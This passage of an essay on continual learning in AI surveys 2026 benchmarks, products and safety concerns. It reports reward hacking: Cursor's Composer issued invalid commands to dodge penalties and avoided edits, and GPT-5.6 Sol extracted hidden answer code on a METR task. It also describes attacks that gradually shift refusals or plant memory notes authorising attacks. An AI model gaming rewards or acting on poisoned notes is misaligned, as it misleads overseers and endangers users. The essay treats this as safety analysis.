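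The results of training depend just as much on what the model learns from. *RL's Razor* found that training on prepared answers tends to cause more forgetting than training on a model's own attempts. But a model learns little from its own attempts unless some succeed or the feedback explains what went wrong. In the instruction-following task, the feedback after every failure taught much the same lesson, that the rules take priority, which may be why SDPO did so well there. In the database task, the lesson from one query was often a detail specific to that query.

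Finally, the studies measure success at different times. Mirtaheri and colleagues score each task as it arrives and never go back to test for forgetting. GEPA's gain of almost 40 points in finance would count in full under that scoring, even though it had vanished by the end of the next stage. An employer might accept that loss if its agent works on one project at a time, but not if it expects the agent to return to old projects.

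### From 44 tasks to months of work

None of these studies tested a leading model after months of work at a company. Such a model is more than 500 times the size of those tested, if Patel's rough figure of 5 trillion weights is right. The greater size could favour either context or weight updates. Larger models make better use of their context, but this also helps self-distillation, where the teacher relies on context to train the student. This is why SDFT improved with model size in the tests by Shenfeld and colleagues.

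Most tests in the two larger comparisons were also run with the models' reasoning modes turned off. Filbry and colleagues found that models handled evidence far better when they could reason before answering. Reasoning might let a model detect that it hadn't tested its query, and training would then have fewer bad habits to correct. A stronger model also has less to gain on tasks like these, as Qin and colleagues found with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

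The number of tasks in a series can change which method performs best. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) compared an agent that regularly maintained its memory with one that didn't, over 400 tasks. The agent that maintained its memory scored 46% against 47% over the first 100 tasks, but was eight points ahead over the last 100. *MemGuard* (2026) also found that memory methods performed alike early in a series and separated later. Both studies compare memory methods with each other, but the longest series in the main experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues had 44 tasks, so that experiment could easily have missed a similar effect.

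With more experience, the context would run out of room first. The earlier estimate of 12.5 million tokens for six months of work is about 165 times what their agents could retain. An agent would have to select or condense its experience, and the good results for complete past attempts might not hold for shortened ones.

Some results suggest that training may contribute more once the context is full. In the code repository, GRPO stayed about 4 points ahead of context alone on the tasks that came after the context filled up, at least when the context then stayed fixed. It gave no clear benefit when new attempts kept replacing old ones. In two further environments, with 32 and 64 tasks, GRPO added 6.4 and 4.3 points to context alone. Each result comes from a single task order, and some of the lead in the repository may come from updates made before the context was full. The results fit the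 preliminary finding by Lampinen and colleagues that fine-tuning continues to improve with more examples after in-context learning has levelled off.

But long training has its own risks. At eight updates per task, an agent that completed ten tasks a day would make 10,000 updates in six months, compared with 352 in the longest of the main experiments. Mirtaheri and colleagues did not test whether their agents kept their general abilities. *Continual-ARC* cites evidence that models trained with reinforcement learning, which forget little after one new task, can forget severely over a sequence of them. It also cites a study in which a memory that the model kept rewriting helped at first and then got worse, so neither approach has been shown to keep working over a long period.

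Getting enough graded practice is another problem. The agents that gained from GRPO made 32 attempts at every task, and a program graded each one. An editor will not mark 32 versions of the same transcript. Fallah and colleagues' system needed only one pass through each scenario, which is much closer to real work, but it still relied on a program that could check whether every reply had followed the rules.

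If context is better for recent facts and training is better for recurring habits, an agent could use both at different speeds. *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a system that writes strategies to an external memory, which the agent can use immediately, and updates the weights less often, using selected attempts mixed with older ones. The system has to decide which experiences should stay in memory and which should change the weights. According to the paper, earlier methods did not make this choice directly. If the editor's assistant chose wrongly, it would either fill its notes with habits that should have been trained into the weights, or train the magazine's current rule into the weights, making the next policy change harder.

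## Has the lack of continual learning held AI back?

The leading models of 2026 kept fixed weights while people used them. If continual learning is as important as Patel and others think, these models should have struggled that year with unfamiliar problems, long tasks and ordinary jobs.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, built a test of how quickly a system learns something new. The test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowledge from the web is of little use. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

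Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number a fairly good human player needed:

level score = (human's actions / agent's actions)²

If the person took 10 actions and the agent took 20, the agent scores 25% for that level. If it took 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5. An agent that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

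An agent with fixed weights has to work out the rules within its context, so the test measures in-context learning over a long series of actions. The table shows how scores rose on the foundation's private games, as measured with its standard harness.

| Model | Reported | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 |
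| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 |

The May result comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. On a second harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a run on that harness, the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

Part of the rise may come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results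 are consistent with training on the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, some of the gain came from teaching skills in advance, the approach Patel criticises. The foundation tried to limit such gains by making ARC-AGI-3's private games harder than the public ones and different in kind.

### What the second harness preserved

The two harnesses differ in what they carry from one move to the next. With the standard harness, the model writes notes and decides which to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and compact long conversations. The model's weights are the same in both. The table shows Astra's score at each level of reasoning effort.

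| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every turn, much as the editor's assistant starts again every day. When OpenAI kept the reasoning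 and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

These results weaken the claim that a model with fixed weights cannot learn something unfamiliar. Much of what looked like a failure to learn happened because the model lost what it had just worked out. But they also support people who doubt that notes are enough. ARC Prize describes the notes Astra wrote on the standard harness as unusually precise, with a compact notation for objects and plans. At the maximum setting, Astra still scored 36 points lower with those notes than with the adapter. An agent working for months cannot keep all its reasoning in its context, so it would depend much more on notes and summaries.

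Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not a harness built for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An early experiment shows why he excludes such harnesses. Researchers developed a harness on a few of the games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The people who designed that harness had done much of the learning.

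### From a short game to months of work

The median human attempt at one of these games lasted 7.4 minutes. Six months in a job, at eight hours a day for 125 days, is about 8,000 times as long. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most jobs. The score doesn't depend on whether an agent plays its fiftieth game better than its first, so the test is weak evidence about retention. On benchmarks where agents carry experience from task to task, such as Continual Learning Bench, the gains from that experience were much smaller.

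Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI was created. ARC Prize calls the model meaningful progress but does not claim it is AGI. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviews the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. High scores on short games don't show that a model meets that standard, because they don't count the data the model needed before it first saw a game.

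A longer game hints at how AI performs over several days. The testing company Vals AI ran Astra in Minecraft for 141 hours, and it got further than any earlier system, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. But after an exploding monster destroyed the chest holding its best equipment, Astra did little except farm potatoes for several hours. It kept a log with useful corrections, such as a reminder that a tall green object had been sugar cane and not one of those monsters, but it was still slow to recover from the loss, which is the weakness Tworek complained about. This was a single run, and nobody knows whether better memory or different training would have prevented the stall.

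### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A curve of this kind has the form

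chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human's time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, models including Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. It relies on The Information's account of METR's latest update.

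METR acknowledges that its estimates are rough. In January, a new set of tasks and new testing software raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. METR said in March that correcting a statistical mistake had cut recent values by up to 20%, and that results depended more on statistical choices as fewer tasks remained hard for the models. It called any value above 16 hours on the January task set unreliable. In June, METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. For example, the model had extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer to a task. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer tasks but acknowledged that measurement was getting harder. According to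 Faisal, no model met the standard on work that required judgement.

Even with generous allowance for error, the horizon grew severalfold while models' weights stayed fixed after release. This is strong evidence that models don't need to learn on the job to complete long tasks, but weaker evidence that they don't need to for a whole job. The people who set METR's human times know the field but have no earlier experience of the particular task, so the measure compares a model with a skilled newcomer and leaves out what an employee gains from six months in one place.

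Progress as a whole doesn't seem to have slowed either. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a METR study of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast (with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the period before. The estimate includes unreleased Anthropic models, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems that help with AI research. This acceleration would be surprising if the lack of continual learning were delaying everything else, though progress might have been even faster with it.

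### How agents do at real work

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers, reported in the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), look less impressive than METR's. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. In the remaining 65% of these longer tasks, a person had to step in or the agent failed.

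If shorter tasks are easier, these figures imply a 50% horizon of less than four hours, or a tenth of a working week. Naam uses data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it greatly overstate what AI can do. He adds that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to grade them, and that the gap between forecasts and real use is widening.

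The two measures aren't fully comparable. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. The human times may also be based on people with different levels of familiarity with the work. An OpenAI researcher who knows the company's code might finish in four hours what would take a skilled newcomer several days. If OpenAI's estimates are based on people with that familiarity, part of the gap comes from on-the-job experience, which Patel says models lack.

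The pattern of failures suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run models for users. Answering a technical question probably depends on company knowledge at least as much as writing code does. The success rate on the longest tasks also nearly tripled between March and October. It would not have risen so quickly with new models if only learning in deployment could solve the problem.

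Slow adoption doesn't explain OpenAI's figures. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of its researchers ran at least four agents at once, and the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of computation a day. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months to keep the agents. So AI can be valuable without continual learning, at least to people who know its weaknesses and can check its work. Most of the staff interviewed still credited people with the main ideas behind Astra and considered themselves better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue.

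Elsewhere, slow adoption could matter more. A company that has barely begun to use agents will see little effect on its earnings, however well the agents learn. But earnings would change just as little if employees spent the time they saved checking the agents' work for mistakes, or if the agents never learned how the company works.

Unreliability is the best explanation for OpenAI's results, but it is hard to separate from the lack of continual learning. A new employee is unreliable too, and becomes less so because colleagues correct her and she remembers. An agent might first make a mistake for reasons unrelated to memory, then keep making it because it doesn't retain corrections. To separate the two causes, a company would have to compare an agent that retains corrections with a stateless baseline on the same work, because overall success rates and earnings can't distinguish them.

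### The forecasts so far

In January, Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected continual learning to get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. This was the boldest dated prediction, and the table lists it with other forecasts.

| Forecast | Due | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas: a satisfying solution | End of 2026 | Published experiments do not support it |
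| Patel: companies release something they call continual learning | December 2026 | Memory products exist, but whether they count depends on the definition |
| Lambert: memory features start to seem magical | Early 2027 | Not yet due, and hard to judge |
| Amodei: a good chance of a solution within one or two years | February 2027 to February 2028 | Not yet due |
| A writer of *AI 2027*: even odds of human-level learning on the job | End of 2028 | Not yet due |
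| Patel: even odds of the same | 2032 | Not yet due |

At the start of the year, the most prominent proposed solution was Google's Nested Learning, but even its lead researcher, Ali Behrouz, doubted it would be enough. Bing Liu told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just made models forget a little less. The roboticist Chris Paxton noted that Nested Learning's Hope model had at most 1.3 billion weights and seemed far from useful beyond toy tasks. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more optimistic and thought the field needed three to five more major papers.

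The year's products, such as Anthropic's memory files and OpenAI's compaction, mostly improved memory around a fixed model. In June, Patel was still calling learning on the job the next big breakthrough. In the experiments published by November, models learned a few skills in sequence or a long list of facts, and adding weight updates to a good record of past attempts produced only a small, uncertain gain. Continual learning improved in 2026 by the functional definition, but no published demonstration would make Douglas right by the stricter standard of a worker who keeps getting better for months.

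He could still be right about something outsiders can't see. Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observes that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. A company might also have a method that works but costs too much to offer to every customer.

Patel's expectation of gradual progress has held up better. In December 2025 he compared continual learning to in-context learning, which researchers were still improving years after GPT-3. Memory across sessions has developed in roughly that way so far, but learning within a session has improved abruptly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50% in March 2026 and 62.7% six months later, a jump that was almost impossible to foresee from the first score. A poor result on today's tests of learning across months of work would be an equally weak reason to expect a long wait.

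## Could a deployed model be allowed to keep changing?

A method for learning from users' work could succeed in experiments and still be hard to put into a product. The developer would have to decide which users' experience updates which model, pay to serve the updated models, and take responsibility for a model that differs from the one it tested. It could update one shared model from all its users, keep separate weights for each customer, or collect experience and retrain every few months.

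### Who shares the weights

Periodic retraining is closest to current practice. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), most developers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new model every few months. The table compares the likely effects of the three arrangements.

| | One shared model, updated often | Separate weights for each customer | Periodic retraining |
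|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | One customer's material could surface in another's answers | Material stays with the customer, but colleagues may see things they shouldn't | Time to filter the material, but the developer must store it until then |
| Serving cost | One set of weights, with constant training | Extra storage and computation for each customer | One set of weights, with occasional large training runs |
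| Spread of errors | To every user within hours | To one customer, where fewer people would notice | To every user, but after longer testing |
| Undoing an update | Restoring an old copy also loses everyone's later lessons | Delete or restore one customer's weights | Restore the previous release, or remove the bad data and retrain |

Separate weights cost more to serve because users can no longer share the same computation so easily, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out. Normally the hardware reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token for many people. Llama 3 70B has 140 GB of weights, which take about 0.02 seconds to read at 8 TB a second. If 50 customers each had a full copy, reading all the copies would take almost 0.9 seconds. Adapters avoid most of this extra reading. If each were 0.4% of the model's size, as in the earlier LoRA example, the hardware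 would read one copy of the model and 50 adapters, or 168 GB, a fifth more than the model alone.

### Cursor's shared model

Cursor's Tab model, which suggests programmers' next edits, learns from whether they accept its suggestions. Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

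0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. In 2025 it took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), which suggests the model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

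In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar process for Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights.
3. It runs automatic tests to check that the new version has not become significantly worse.
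4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with real users, edits by Composer 1.5 remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but they come from real work, which Patel complains most developers waste.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Cursor originally discarded any attempt that included an invalid tool command. Suppose a task has a 30% chance of success, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. An honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a deliberately invalid command gets the attempt discarded and avoids the penalty. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting those attempts as failures. It also learned to avoid risky edits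 by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to detect with real users, because cheating on a simulated task just raises the model's score. But users can only notice a faulty version after it is released. If a new version came out every five hours and an error took a week to find, up to 33 newer versions could build on it. Restoring the version from before the error would discard a week of improvements, so it may be more practical to correct the reward and keep training, as Cursor did.

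Composer's users usually respond within an hour. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, though each response will then be about a finished piece of work. A shared model also can't satisfy customers who want opposite things unless it can tell from the context which customer it is working for. If one magazine keeps speakers' hesitations and another removes them, training on both would otherwise teach the model a compromise. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

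### Engram's separate weights for each team

The start-up Engram wants to give every team its own weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, co-founder Jessy Lin says that much of what people want a model to learn is private or conflicts with what others want. The company trains adapters on a team's documents, its conversations with agents and its feedback. Engram's chief technology officer, Sabri Eyuboglu, created the Cartridges method, according to Venture Capital Access Online.

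The founders expect this to save a lot of computation. Dan Biderman, the other founder in the interview, says that a trained model could answer some questions in 100 tokens where the best general models would need 100,000, because it wouldn't have to search the team's files. The saving depends on how many such questions the team asks. If training took as much computation as processing 100 million tokens, the team would have to ask about 1,000 of them before it saved anything, and every major change to its work would require more training.

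Biderman's case against keeping documents in the cache is less convincing. He says the cache for one Wikipedia article of a few tens of kilobytes can take 80 GB. At four bytes per token, a 50 KB article has about 12,500 tokens. At the rate calculated earlier for Llama 3 70B, the cache for those tokens would take about 4 GB, which is still large for one article but far less than 80 GB.

Separate weights keep data private between companies more easily than between colleagues. A file system can hide a list of salaries from most of a team, but if Engram trains an adapter on that list, anyone who uses the adapter might be able to extract a salary. Engram would have to leave such files out of the training data or train more than one adapter for the team.

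Engram also needs access to a model's weights, so it works most easily with open models and must partner with the developer to adapt a closed one. Biderman acknowledges that facts that change often are hard to store in weights, and says that how to choose between storing something in the weights and looking it up is an unsolved problem. Engram launched in 2026 with $98 million in funding. AI Engineer reports that its products with Notion, which makes workplace software, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, are still in development, and that its work on Microsoft 365 is a pilot. Engram has not yet shown that a team's model keeps improving over months of use.

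### Tests and training for a fixed model

Before a major release, developers run benchmarks and ask testers to provoke harmful behaviour, then publish the results in a document called a model card or system card. Chan (2026) argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that the results describe only the model the developer tested. If its weights change after release, the results may no longer apply, and current tests cost too much to run continually.

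Chan makes the same argument about alignment, the training that gives a model its intended values and behaviour. Developers do much of this through reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. This stage is large and expensive, and she says they cannot keep repeating it. Cursor has shown that frequent reinforcement learning is feasible, but each of its updates only slightly adjusts the model towards writing code that users want, and does not repeat the original alignment training.

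Ordinary fine-tuning can already damage a model's alignment, since safe behaviour is one of the earlier abilities that new training can make it forget. Chan cites a finding that even harmless, widely used datasets can make a model less safe. In another of her examples, training on a small collection of web text turned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b back into something like a raw text predictor.

Side effects can also be hard to predict. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, cites a model that began to mention goblins more often after training rewarded a "nerdy" personality. More seriously, fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour has produced bad behaviour in unrelated areas. An attacker might exploit such effects by giving a model a long series of innocent-looking chemistry lessons that gradually change what it refuses. One attacker would contribute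 very little of the data for a model that learns from millions of users, but a careless or hostile person might contribute a tenth of the data for a model that learns from a ten-person team.

Chan thinks better continual learning could solve part of the problem. She borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's image of a web of beliefs, in which experience easily changes beliefs at the edge but rarely those at the centre. A model might similarly update its facts freely while methods such as replay or elastic weight consolidation protected its central values. Researchers would have to find those values in the network and make sure they were the right ones to protect.

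### Amodei's suggestion and the problem of memory

In February 2026, Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat that leaving out continual learning might be one way to make AI systems safe. He said that fixed weights had made alignment easier because every copy of an agent is like the same person, even when millions of copies face different situations. Learning on the job, he said, would bring new alignment problems, and he thought it might not be needed. He also thought a treaty that ruled out one path of development might be more realistic than broader limits, though he remained sceptical. In the same month, however, he told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning.

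The main weakness of this suggestion is that an agent with fixed weights can also change after testing. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that its memories and the current conversation affect its output, so fixing the weights removes only one source of change. In tests by Chen and colleagues, new notes alone made an agent much more likely to ask for missing details, and later notes reversed most of that change. A similar change in how often an agent refused dangerous requests would be a safety problem.

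Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, stated this concern in the title of a post, "LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment". *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* recommends the post and describes one way alignment could fail. Alignment training shapes behaviour using the concepts a model has at the time, such as what counts as deception or harm. If the model later learns to classify a request differently, it may comply where it once refused, even if its values seem unchanged. The essay is about learning in weights, but notes could have the same effect. For example, an agent might save a note that all requests from a certain address are authorised security tests, and then help that sender with an attack it would otherwise refuse.

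Herd considers some form of continual learning inevitable. In a comment on the essay, he wrote that nobody knows how much of it would undermine current assumptions about alignment. He had become somewhat more optimistic since his post, though still not very optimistic.

A ban on weight updates would therefore keep an agent's behaviour constant only if it also restricted memory. It would still make changes easier to inspect and undo. A person can read the note about security tests and delete it, and clearing the agent's memory restores the system that the developer tested.

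### Retesting after an update

In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has a model that updates every minute, which would produce 500 × 60 × 24 = 720,000 new versions a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing a system after every change ideal, but infeasible when changes are frequent and specific to each user.

A developer with one shared model can at least run automatic tests before each release, as Cursor does, but small risks accumulate over many releases. If one update in 100 is harmful and the tests catch 95% of those, six months of releases every five hours, or about 864 updates, carry a 35% chance that at least one harmful update gets through. The developer would also need to compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version. Otherwise, 100 updates that each made the model worse by a barely noticeable 0.1 points could add up to a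 loss of 10 points.

Chan warns that a model may adapt to tests that are repeated, especially if the results affect its training. The developer would need some tests whose results never influence an update, and would have to replace those tests over time.

Chan suggests two kinds of check that take fewer resources. Classifiers can monitor a model in use, including small ones, called probes, that read the model's internal activity with a fraction of the computation needed to run another language model. Metamorphic tests check that irrelevant changes to an input do not change the output. If the editor's magazine changes its rule about hesitations, the correct transcript changes too, but swapping the speakers' names should still not affect how the assistant edits it. She notes that researchers have not yet applied either method to continual learning, and that these methods would probably not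 be enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that monitors set up for the released model can raise false alarms or miss new failures after it changes, so the monitors may need updating as well.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes over time. Before release, developers would put copies through many simulated histories, with ordinary and hostile users, and measure how often the copies end up behaving badly. After release, monitors would try to predict how each copy's behavior will change. If 300 simulated histories produced no failures, the developer could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%. With a million customers, there could still be almost 10,000 failures, and real users may do things that nobody thought to simulate. The researchers also accept that some systems may be inherently hard to predict.

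*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* points out that continual learning is difficult to prepare for because language models largely lack the ability and nobody knows what form it will take. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend starting with the memory systems already in use. Some of the necessary oversight may also develop for other reasons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws requiring testing and auditing of the most advanced AI, along with outside evaluators with access much like that of employees. If a model changed every few hours, a report on any one version would soon be out of date, but evaluators inside the company could examine the update process itself.
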